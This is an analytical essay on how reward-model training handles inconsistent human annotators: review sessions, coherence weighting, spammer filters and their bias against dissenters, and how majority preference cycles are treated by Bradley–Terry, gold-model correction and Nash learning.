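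1. The developer saves all her original answers and says nothing about consistency until she has finished judging, so that she doesn't try to remember what she chose before.
2. The software mixes the three conflicts with three pairs on which she gave the same answer twice. All six come with the same instructions, so seeing a pair again does not imply that she made a mistake.
3. For each pair Hana sees the whole conversation, both replies and her two answers with their dates. She also sees any relevant fact that someone has checked, such as that one of the rights in reply A does not apply to small firms.
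4. Hana says whether she was answering the same question both times. She might explain that in her first judgement she took the user to be asking about the law, and in her second she noticed how frightened they sounded. The developer then knows that the prompt is ambiguous.
5. She can choose A, choose B, say that the replies are equally good, say that she can't compare them, or keep both of her answers. The screen preselects nothing, and her pay is the same whatever she does.
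6. A week later she judges the pairs again without seeing any earlier answers, which shows whether her revisions have lasted.

The developer can then replace her two conflicting answers with a single term in the training loss:

$$\ell = -v\,\big[t\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-t)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score of A minus the score of B, $t$ records Hana's judgement and $v$ is its weight. If she settles on A and chooses it again a week later, $t=1$ and $v=1$. If she calls the replies equally good, $t=\tfrac12$, which pulls the two scores together. If she can't compare them, $v=0$, which leaves the pair out. If she stands by both answers, $t=\tfrac12$ and $v=1$, which gives each answer half the weight. A developer might want to raise $v$ above 1 because Hana has thought harder about these pairs, but should first use pairs with known answers to check that revised judgements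 are more accurate.

Weighting by repeat agreement would lower the weight of all 200 of Hana's judgements, including many that she would never change, whereas the session affects only the pairs she reviews. She made the same choice on 17 of 20 repeated pairs, so each judgement would have a raw weight of 0.85. Over 200 pairs, this would be equivalent to losing 30 judgements.

Its weakness is that it corrects only the conflicts the developer has found. If Hana is equally changeable on the 180 pairs she judged only once, she would reverse about 27 of those judgments on a second look, but the session does not cover them. Her explanations may help the developer find some of them. If she says she had been trusting legal claims without checking them, the developer can send her the other pairs that involve the law.

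The review session also has to do better than asking a third time. If an annotator follows her own view 80% of the time on every pair, then after two conflicting answers a third will match her view 80% of the time without any discussion. A developer could send half the conflicts to a review session and half to a third judgement, and compare the results on pairs with known answers.

The cost of reviewing conflicts seems manageable. In the budget example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators repeat 100 items each. At a repeat agreement of 68%, they would produce 160 conflicts. If reviewing one takes as long as three ordinary judgements, the reviews would cost $240, about the same as the repeats.

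Ben repeats every choice, so he has no conflicts to review. But he would still see some of the pairs he judged consistently, along with any checked facts. If he learns that the more confident answer overstates a dose, he may change his mind. A coherence weight could not change his mind, because it could only affect how much his choices count.

### Pressure towards a tidy answer

People may revise their answers because they think the developer wants them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tested whether people regard their violations of axioms as mistakes, and that both main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". Even a neutral screen that shows two conflicting answers side by side suggests something needs fixing.

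In an online follow-up, Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people through Prolific, the platform that Wu used for the choice-blindness experiment, and tested only the independence axiom and its silly opposite. 75% of participants adopted the axiom and 25% adopted the opposite rule. When participants' choices broke a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whichever rule it was. A developer who looked only at the revised choices could not have told thoughtful correction from compliance or confusion.

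Participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts with the axiom and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices about as often as they dropped the axiom (27% and 30%). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people who change their choices to fit a rule are not always the ones who have thought hardest about it.

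Fatigue works in the opposite direction. In the laboratory, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a gap that could be due to chance. In a version where keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, people had more conflicts to review, and the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%. This is a problem for one procedure Mongin discusses, which counts people as irrational if they endorse a rule, see that their choices break it and still persist. A developer who filtered annotators this way might mostly remove the tired ones, though short sessions would help.

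Financial incentives could distort annotators' revisions more than wording could. If annotators learn that consistent people get more work or better pay, they will revise towards whatever looks consistent, and may start following simple rules such as always choosing the longer reply. Rawls's first two conditions exclude judgements made under that kind of pressure, as does Brandt's ban on rewards and punishments. The developer should therefore not use the session's results to decide pay or future work.

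The developer can also measure the pressure. Some of the pairs on which Hana was consistent will come with no new facts, so she has little reason to change them. The developer could add a few reviews that mention a rule she has no reason to follow, such as choosing the reply with fewer paragraphs, and ask in the same neutral words whether she wants to keep her answer. If she revises these about as often as she revises her real conflicts, the developer should train on her original answers instead.

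## Who loses influence when annotators are weighted or filtered

An annotator who reviews her own contradictions keeps her full influence on the reward model. Weighting and filtering are cheaper, but they shift influence from some annotators to others. They are usually meant to reduce the effect of careless work, but filters also remove annotators who did the work properly and disagreed with their colleagues.

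### Spammers and dissenters

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well common filters remove spammers, meaning people whom a dataset's creators had excluded after checking the quality of their work. The test required datasets that had kept the spammers' answers and a record of who the spammers were. Of the 22 datasets the researchers considered, only two qualified. (MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets behind the RGPO results, have no such record.)

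The first dataset was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 items on a three-point scale. Of these people, 19 (15%) were spammers. The second was a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, in which 207 people answered the same 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale. Of these, 40 (19%) were spammers.

The researchers scored every annotator in three ways and removed people from the bottom of each ranking upwards:

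- Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Each annotator's score was their average kappa with everyone else.
- CrowdTruth multiplies an annotator's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the combined label, and counts disagreement on ambiguous items less.
- MACE assumes that every item has a true answer. An annotator either gives that answer, with a probability that the model treats as their competence, or picks one according to a personal habit.

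Kappa and CrowdTruth measure agreement between annotators, and MACE, like the latent-truth methods, infers the true answers from all the annotators' responses, so none of these scores measures coherence.

A filter is accurate to the extent that it removes spammers and keeps everyone else. Removing nobody is already right about 85% of the annotators in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey. If a filter removes $S$ spammers and $G$ genuine annotators from a group of $N$, its accuracy changes by

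$$\frac{S-G}{N}$$

so filtering helps only while spammers outnumber genuine annotators among those removed. In the survey, none of the methods ever achieved this, which means that at every cut-off at least half of the people removed were genuine. In DICES-350, kappa and MACE did achieve it when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2–4%, or three to five people. CrowdTruth quickly became worse than removing nobody.

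Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average label on each item after filtering with the average among genuine annotators. A good filter should bring the two closer. In the survey, the gap hardly changed until a method had removed about 5% of annotators, then grew. In DICES-350, it grew fastest with CrowdTruth, which also reduced the variety of answers the most.

The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators. That means at most six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey would stay. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the original quality checks may have misclassified some people, since an honest annotator can fail an attention check. Still, a developer who uses these filters to remove the bottom 20% will probably lose many genuine annotators.

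### Spammers who never waver

The filters failed partly because they are suited to catching spammers who answer at random, and few real spammers did. Most gave a mix of answers that looked like other annotators'. Those who stood out gave unusually uniform answers.

An annotator who gives every reply the same label can still agree with the majority often. Suppose most annotators call 70 of 100 replies safe. Someone who clicks "safe" every time agrees with them on 70 replies. Someone who reads every reply, and thinks that 35 of those 70 are unsafe but agrees about the other 30, matches them on only 65. A filter based on raw agreement would remove the careful reader first.

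Kappa's correction for chance did not help here in Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, even though it gives a person who always clicks "safe" a score of zero. Kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE could all find simulated spammers who answered at random, but kappa and CrowdTruth performed equally badly when the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE found all of these spammers in DICES-350 but failed in the survey, where the same answer was the most common one for most questions, so the spammers matched the "truth" that MACE had inferred.

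These people would also pass a repeat test. Someone who always answers "safe" has perfect repeat agreement, and someone who answers at random but chooses "safe" 95% of the time will repeat 90.5% of their ratings by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses how an imbalance between labels affects estimates of reliability. For repeated ratings, a developer can correct for the imbalance by comparing an annotator's repeat agreement with the agreement expected if they gave their usual mix of answers at random. The annotator who randomly answers "safe" 95% of the time does no better than that.

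Coherence scores have one advantage over the three filters. They compare annotators only with themselves, so an annotator who consistently disagrees with the others keeps her full weight. For example, a devout annotator who marks every joke about prayer as unsafe will have low agreement with a secular team, but her answers will be consistent. Neither dataset asked anyone the same question twice, so we can't tell how many of the genuine annotators the filters removed would have passed a repeat test.

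### Strict and permissive annotators

A consistency score can still favour one side of a disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for annotators in PluriHarms, who rated harm from 0 to 100. The ratio is low when a person's ratings vary less within a theme than they do overall. Annotators with below-median ratios gave ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than those with above-median ratios. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average rating was −0.65.

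The average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators differ by 13.19 points, so removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. The paper's abstract instead states that this filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points.

The effect on majority labels is also unclear. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half gave a different label for 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so for 11. The abstract gives the share of flipped labels as 18.6%, but the description of the simulation doesn't include the total number of prompts. If the 18.6% refers only to the 17 flips, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both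 counts, there were about 150, and keeping only the more consistent half changed about 11% of the labels. Splitting the annotators into random halves would also have flipped some close cases, so the flips can't all be attributed to consistency without that comparison.

As well as careless people, the ratio can penalise people who rightly rate prompts on the same theme differently, and those people may look permissive too. These results therefore don't necessarily show that careful people recognise harm and careless people miss it. Suppose Ivan rates prompts mainly by topic and Julia rates them by what the user wants to do. Each theme contains three innocent questions followed by two dangerous requests.

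| | Self-harm | Privacy | Average rating | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 60, 60, 60, 65, 65 | 77 | 0.03 |
| Julia | 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 | 42 | 1.1 |

Julia looks more permissive and less consistent than Ivan. Yet each could repeat their own ratings exactly next month, and only Julia distinguishes a worried parent from someone asking for methods. A panel of people like Ivan would call all ten prompts harmful, while a panel of people like Julia would call four harmful. If PluriHarms contains enough annotators of both kinds, the correlation of −0.65 could arise without anyone being careless.

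Some permissive annotators may have been careless, for instance by clicking on low numbers without reading. Exact repeats would help settle this, but PluriHarms has none. It also has no answer key, so the flipped labels show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. In one prompt, a user asks which household items people misuse for self-injury, because the user wants to avoid them. If a filter changed the majority label on a prompt like that from harmless to harmful, a model could learn to refuse someone who was trying to stay safe.

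A developer who wants a more cautious model can lower the cut-off for "harmful" from 50 to 40 and disclose the change. Removing the permissive half of the annotators because their ratings are "inconsistent" has a similar effect, but it disguises a decision about values as quality control.

### A difference that demographics may not reveal

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether the ratio depended on who the annotators were. Their statistical model covered 97 people and included race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures. None had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency is not specific to particular demographic groups.

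That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Women's ratios were an estimated 0.044 higher than those of other annotators. Annotators differed little overall, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 in the same model, so the estimated gap is about half a standard deviation. Its margin of error runs from roughly zero to a full standard deviation. With 97 people, the study could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter for weighting.

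Even if there is no such difference, people who share an opinion but not an age, race or sex can still lose influence. A filter could remove most of the permissive annotators, and a developer who checked only whether it had removed equal shares of men and women, or of Black and white annotators, might find nothing wrong.

### Unpopular opinions

A developer could try to avoid the problem by predicting each annotator's answers separately instead of combining them into one label, an approach researchers call perspectivist. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 such algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each annotator, they compared the algorithms' prediction error with the average share of other people who rated the same text differently.

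The algorithms were worse at predicting the ratings of people who disagreed more with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in squared error, as a share of the scale's squared range. On a 100-point scale, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25. The number of ratings a person had contributed made no significant difference, so collecting more ratings from the same dissenters may not be enough to close the gap.

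Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards people with popular opinions, but random answering would also fit their data. An annotator who answers at random will disagree with others more often and can't be predicted well, however fair the algorithm. Having annotators rate the same items again could separate the two explanations. If the algorithms also do badly on dissenters who nearly always repeat their own ratings, the problem is in the algorithms. Using a coherence score for this test seems better than using it to cut the dissenters' weight.

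Some weighting methods, such as RE-PO, treat an answer to which the model assigned a low probability as a probable mistake. If models are worse at predicting people with unusual views, these methods will more often treat those people's honest answers as probable mistakes.

Common measures of data quality can encourage the same outcome. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that standard agreement measures favour datasets without dissenters. For example, if nine annotators always agree and a tenth differs from them on 30 of 100 items, the average agreement between pairs of annotators is 94%. Dropping the tenth raises it to 100%, whether she was wrong on those 30 items or the only one who was right.

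Clearer instructions can also raise agreement, so Munir and colleagues go too far in suggesting that high agreement requires removing people or labels. But they also describe annotators who suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, since they may not get paid otherwise. Their dissent disappears before anyone applies a filter, and it can't be detected from the agreement score.

### When one group wavers more

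Coherence weights can reduce a group's influence even if its members hold the same range of opinions as everyone else. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and that most annotation tasks are unusable on one. If a developer makes the task work on phones, the new annotators may well contradict themselves more often, because comparing two long responses is harder on a small screen.

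Suppose phone users make up 30 of 100 annotators and repeat 68% of their choices, while the other 70 annotators repeat 82%. Weighting annotators by repeat agreement reduces the phone users' share of the total weight from 30% to 26%. Using the voting weights from the earlier table, 1.39 and 2.20, reduces it to 21%.

The phone users had already lost some influence before the developer applied any weights. If all 30 favour response A, and each picks their favoured response 80% of the time, their answers split 24 to 6, a lead of 18 votes instead of 30. The other 70, who pick their favoured response 90% of the time, would produce a lead of 56 if they all favoured B. The phone users therefore have 24% of the influence on the result with equal weights, and only 17% after the voting weights, which penalise them a second time for the same noise.

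A developer could rescale the weights so that each group keeps its original share of the total, while still giving more weight to the steadier members within each group. That would undo the second loss but not the first. To undo both, the developer could ask the phone users each question several times and take their most frequent answer, or give them a better interface. Whether the phone users are entitled to a fixed share depends on why the developer asked them.

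### Grounds for discounting a judgement

Coyne does not discuss coherence weighting, but his account of three roles for annotators makes it fairly clear when a low weight would be justified in each role, and the answer differs between them.

Suppose a company is deciding whether its chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Coyne sees no objectively correct tone, and he thinks the company's ownership of the product gives it good grounds to choose. Annotators then stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every reply. The InstructGPT researchers described their annotators roughly this way, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

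In this role an annotator has no grounds for complaint if the company overrules her, so the company may also weight her answers by coherence, but it has little reason to because it can compare them directly with its own. Coherence is mainly useful for diagnosing why she disagrees with the company. If she disagrees in the same way every time, someone should explain the policy to her again. She may need more time if her disagreements are random.

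The company should also test how consistently its own designers answer. Suppose they follow their own settled view only 80% of the time when they write the reference answers. An annotator who follows that view 90% of the time will match their answers on just 74% of items ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$). She would fall below a 75% cut-off even though she follows their view more consistently than they do.

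When annotators give evidence about a fact, such as whether a reply gives the right dose of a medicine, their judgements count because they help the developer find the truth. Discounting an annotator is therefore justified if she is less likely to be right. Coherence is then a stand-in for accuracy, with all the problems that annotators like Ben raise. Accuracy on dose questions with known answers would be a better basis for the weights.

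Even on factual questions, a developer should be careful about discounting unusual answers. Coyne argues that the people affected by a harm may be the only ones who can anticipate it, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. If one annotator in 20 uses a wheelchair and notices that a travel plan is impossible for her, the other 19 annotators' approval of the plan is not independent evidence that she is wrong.

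In Coyne's second version of the evidence role, annotators give evidence about a community, such as whether its members are offended when a chatbot repeats swear words from a popular song. The developer is polling that community, and someone who wavers is as much a member of it as someone who doesn't.

In this case the correct adjustment for incoherence runs in the opposite direction. Count each choice of "offensive" as +1 and each choice of "not offensive" as −1. A person who finds the song offensive, and gives her own view with probability $q$, has an average score of

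$$q-(1-q)=2q-1$$

instead of 1. Dividing by $2q-1$ restores her to a full vote. The weight for a poll therefore falls as coherence rises, while the weight for settling a fact goes up:

| Repeat agreement | Chance of giving own view ($q$) | Weight for settling a fact | Weight for a poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 70% | 0.85 | 2.50 |
| 68% | 80% | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| 82% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.25 |
| 90.5% | 95% | 2.94 | 1.11 |

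The weight for a poll assumes that the annotator has a view, so it would suit Dana, who has mild preferences, but not Eli, who often has none. It also becomes unstable when repeat agreement is near 50%, and 20 repeated questions are too few to justify giving one person 2.5 votes. It is safer to apply the correction to a whole group's results, or to ask people more than once. Still, the table shows that the same repeat test can justify opposite weights, depending on what the developer wants to know.

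Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but thinks that whether a chatbot should decline to say is a matter for democratic input. On such questions, he imagines annotators as a "mini-legislature" with authority. Their decisions give the developer reasons to act because of who the annotators are, even if the developer thinks the decisions are mistaken.

If annotators hold authority, weighting them by coherence is no more justified than taking away part of a legislator's vote because she voted differently last year. Coyne similarly argues that it makes little sense to treat annotators as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with one another. Which annotators are included can affect the outcome. Munir and colleagues cite a study of "jury learning", which lets a developer choose whose opinions a model should follow. In that study,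 changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments.

A developer could still exclude a computer script, or someone who had not read the question, since neither is exercising judgement. The fair remedy would be to replace that annotator with a person drawn at random from the same part of the population, because only deleting the answers would reduce that group's influence.

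In Coyne's view, annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. Most paid annotation teams meet neither condition, so the argument for equal voice doesn't apply to them. Their members can't object that a low weight takes away a vote they were entitled to, though they may have other complaints, for example if it affects their pay.

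Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality that a developer wants to train, so that one team might judge doses and another political refusals. The developer could then apply a coherence weight only to the first team's judgements. A single score for "overall helpfulness" makes this impossible because it combines facts, community standards and matters of taste.

### Extra votes for better judges

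Political philosophers have long argued about whether better judges should have more votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving most adults a vote and better-educated people more than one. He would have used occupation as a rough guide, so that a foreman might have more votes than a labourer. As safeguards, he proposed that poor people should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination, and that the educated should never have enough votes to overrule everyone else combined.

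The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if education can improve people's political judgement, more educated people may also differ in ways that make their judgement worse, such as sharing the prejudices of their class or race, and these could cancel out the benefit. A defender of plural voting, which gives more educated people extra votes, could try to fix this by spreading those votes evenly across known groups. Estlund replies that there may be other biases that nobody has identified, and that people could reasonably reject the scheme because of them.

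Similarly, in PluriHarms, a score meant to measure consistency favoured people with strict views about harm. The demographic variables did not explain who scored well, so balancing the weights by race or sex would probably have left most of this advantage in place. The researchers could detect the advantage only because they had compared the scores with the ratings.

Equal weights can also carry hidden bias. If a team consists mostly of young graduates, giving each member one vote preserves whatever views young graduates share. The possibility of bias alone therefore can't decide between the two schemes. But Estlund's case for equality doesn't depend on equal votes producing the best decisions. He holds that giving some people more power than others needs a justification every reasonable person could accept, and a suspicion of hidden bias is enough to defeat many such justifications.

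This objection is much weaker when a developer can check the answers. If coherent annotators are right more often about doses, and are equally accurate on doses for children, pregnant women and old people, there is little reason to suspect that favouring them introduces a bias. The objection is strongest for harmfulness, offensiveness and political refusals, where there may be no answer key and a hidden bias could go unnoticed for years.

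Before training, a developer can at least check whether the coherence weights favour a particular opinion. The developer combines the labels using the weights, then shuffles the same weights among the annotators a thousand times, recombining the labels each time. If, for example, the real weights raise the average harm rating by six points while shuffled weights rarely move it by more than one, the weights favour an opinion as well as consistency. The developer then has to decide whether that opinion deserves the extra influence.

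## When individuals are coherent and the group is not

Annotators' combined judgements can be incoherent even when each annotator is coherent. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery, and three annotators compare three replies. Reply A works through the finances, reply B is a question about what the user wants from life, and reply C describes how bakeries usually fail.

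| Annotator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi | A | B | C |
| Lena | B | C | A |
| Marek | C | A | B |

Kofi, Lena and Marek each have a transitive ranking and would give the same answers next month. But Kofi and Marek prefer A to B, Kofi and Lena prefer B to C, and Lena and Marek prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. One person's preferences can form a cycle in the same way if she prefers whichever option wins on more criteria, with the criteria in place of people.

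Coherence weights can't remove the cycle, since all three annotators would get full weight. Even with unequal weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, any two annotators outvote the third, so the cycle remains. It disappears only if one annotator outweighs the other two combined, and that annotator then decides every comparison alone.

### What a reward model learns from a cycle

A two-to-one majority corresponds to a score gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. To match all three majorities, A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but for any set of scores

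$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same proportions to show that no single score can fit a preference cycle.

The Bradley–Terry model fits best when the number of votes it predicts for each response equals the number that response received. Each response won three of its six votes, so all three get the same score, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per vote, against 0.637 for a model that predicted the true 67% majority in each pair, a difference that is easy to miss. Annotators who voted at random would be expected to produce the same scores, so a developer has to look at the votes to see that these three annotators had firm preferences that conflicted.

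Most cycles are less symmetrical. Suppose ten annotators judge the replies, four with Kofi's ranking, two with Lena's and four with Marek's.

| Comparison | Votes | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% to 20% | 63% to 37% |
| B against C | 60% to 40% | 43% to 57% |
| C against A | 60% to 40% | 43% to 57% |

The model ranks the replies A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities. The order A, B, C would have contradicted only one. The model's ranking is still defensible because it matches the vote totals (12 out of 20 for A, 10 for C and 8 for B). A's wide win over B counts for more than its narrow loss to C.

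### When a score can represent the majority

Liu and colleagues count a reward model as capturing a group's preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the model gives the preferred response a higher score, by any margin. They prove that if there are no ties, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

No scores can match a cycle, because a response would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. Otherwise, one could start anywhere and keep moving to a response that beats the current one until a response came up twice, which would be a cycle. The unbeaten response gets the highest score, and the same step is repeated with the rest. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer needs to check only triples.

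The theorem shows that suitable scores exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In another of their examples, two annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and three other annotators rank them C, A, B. The majority preferences contain no cycle, and C beats each of the other responses by three votes to two. But across all pairwise comparisons, A wins seven votes and C wins six, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks A first.

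### How likely cycles are

If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, there are $6^3=216$ combinations. The majority preference forms a cycle only if the annotators hold the three rankings in the bakery example, or the same three reversed. Each set can be assigned to the annotators in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is $12/216$, or 5.6%. With a very large number of annotators, the chance rises to about 8.8%.

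The chance grows quickly with the number of responses. For $n$ responses and at least three annotators, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle})\ \ge\ 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about growing numbers of annotators, but it is the number of responses that grows.) A rough calculation for three annotators with random rankings shows why. Divide 150 responses into 50 separate triples. Each has a 17 in 18 chance of containing no cycle, so the chance that all 50 escape is about 6%. At least one cycle is therefore 94% likely, even without counting the other half a million triples.

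The theorem needs fairly strong assumptions. Every annotator has a strict ranking and forms it independently of the others. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the Luce model, in which each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. Under that model, an annotator ranks the responses from best to worst by drawing them one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to weight. The weights must stay within a fixed range however many responses there are.

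The second version is more realistic, but it makes the result less damaging to reward models than it first appears. Under the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks response $i$ above response $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\log\lambda_i$ as the score, so a reward model could represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel differs from the population by chance. They would disappear as the panel grew if the set of responses were fixed and their weights were different. Cycles are also rarer when some responses are clearly better. If three responses have weights of 9, 3 and 1, so that 75% of people prefer each to the next, the chance of a cycle among three annotators falls from 5.6% to 0.8%.

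Kofi, Lena and Marek could instead represent three large camps with lasting differences of opinion. Hiring more people from each camp would not remove the resulting cycle. This kind of cycle is more serious for a reward model, and the theorem doesn't establish how common it is.

Majority cycles do occur in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found one in a poll of Danish voters about their preferred prime minister. One example doesn't establish how often cycles occur, and neither does the 5.6% figure, because people don't choose their opinions at random. If most people share a view, cycles will be rarer than 5.6%, but they could be more common on topics that divide people in several ways.

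Dong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from failing to distinguish responses that people distinguish, and the other from pooled preferences that no score can reproduce. As the model's representation of the responses became more detailed, the first part shrank and the second grew. In the bakery example, a reward model that couldn't distinguish A from C would have to score them equally and would not encounter the full cycle, while a model that could distinguish them would.

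But the second part of the loss also includes disagreements that form no cycle. If 75% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C, the majority preference is transitive, yet under the Bradley–Terry model the first two figures imply that the third should be 90%. These results therefore don't show how often majority preferences form a cycle.

A developer could measure this directly, but it would be expensive. Most preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt, and a cycle requires at least three. Even with three, about 31 people would have to judge each pair for the margin of error on a two-thirds majority to exclude an even split.

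### Correcting cycles

Some developers treat a cycle as a sign that labels are wrong. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected from about 40 million public ones. They expect cycles among close responses, on subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and where groups of annotators disagree. They still use the Bradley–Terry model because it is simple and makes their results comparable with other work.

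In their method, people first check a small set of pairs under a detailed protocol. The researchers train a "gold" reward model on the results and use it to check a much larger pool of unverified labels. A label passes if it agrees with the gold model and with either a group of language models or a second reward model. Labels that create cycles in conflict with the gold model are "corrected or down-weighted".

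The gold model gives every response a score, so its ranking can never match a whole cycle. Suppose it ranks the bakery replies A, B, C, and the other checks support that order. Kofi, Lena and Marek together make nine pairwise choices, and five fit the order: all three of Kofi's and one each from Lena and Marek. Filtering deletes the other four, and correction reverses them. Either way, the resulting labels look unanimous, and the language model learns to write A, Kofi's first choice.

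Reversing the labels on discarded pairs can be the right treatment. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed such pairs and added them to the training data, their best model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were probably wrong, given that information-seeking and coding questions made up over 70% of the data. But the researchers observe that the benchmarks' test pairs tend to have a clear winner, so a higher score on them is weak evidence that the original labels on contested questions were mistakes.

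Other researchers remove cycles without a gold model. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) argues that, if one correct ranking exists, a judgement involved in many cycles is more likely to be wrong. Its procedure puts unbeaten responses first and winless responses last, then orders the rest by wins minus losses. In the bakery example, each reply has one win and one loss, so the procedure cannot choose between them.

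*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved results in choosing responses, ranking models and training them. It concludes that most of the cycles were noise. That is a reasonable guess, but any method that needs a ranking should work better on data that contain one, even if some of the deleted disagreement was real.

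### Keeping cycles

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, does without a single score. The developer trains a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another, with both responses as input. Two language models then compete, each trying to write responses that people would prefer to its opponent's. In its basic form the method looks for a language model $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

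$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

On the bakery question, a model that always writes A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes C. A model that writes each reply a third of the time can't be beaten in this way. Whatever the opponent writes, the mixed model's chance of winning is

$$\tfrac13\times\tfrac12+\tfrac13\times\tfrac23+\tfrac13\times\tfrac13=\tfrac12$$

Nash learning therefore produces A, B and C equally often.

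Reinforcement learning on the three equal scores would do something quite different. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give the standard solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. Adding a parameter $\tau$ for the strength of the penalty on departing from the original model gives

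$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. With equal scores nothing changes, so a model that wrote A 70% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. In practice the scores would never be exactly equal. If A happened to score 0.05 more than the others and $\tau$ were 0.01, training would multiply the odds of A by about 148.

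With the team of ten, reinforcement learning with a weak penalty would nearly always produce A, which has the highest score. Nash learning would produce C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. C has the largest share because the only reply that beats it, B, loses so heavily to A.

A third approach uses a score and also represents the cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, express the log-odds of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ as

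$$s_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

The first part is an ordinary score gap. In the second, $v_i$ is a list of numbers that describes response $i$, and the matrix $W$ makes the result change sign when the two responses swap places. If the three bakery replies sit at equal distances around a circle, the second part can favour each one over the next by the same amount. On the original example the scores are equal, the cyclic part supplies the missing 0.69, and the model predicts 67% for every majority. On the team of ten, the scores favour A and the cyclic part accounts for the rest of the votes. (A cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that overall preferences can stay transitive despite one.)

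This describes people's preferences better, but a developer still has to decide what the language model should write. Huang, Li and colleagues use a form of competition between models that relies mainly on the scores at first and gradually adds the cyclic part. They aim for the same kind of equilibrium as Nash learning.

| Method | Kofi, Lena and Marek | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores | Equal, 50% for every pair | A first, then C, then B |
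| Reinforcement learning on those scores, weak penalty | The original model's mix, if scores are exactly equal | Nearly always A |
| Correction by a gold model that ranks A, B, C | Nearly always A | Nearly always A |
| Nash learning, weak penalty | A, B and C a third each | A 20%, B 20%, C 60% |
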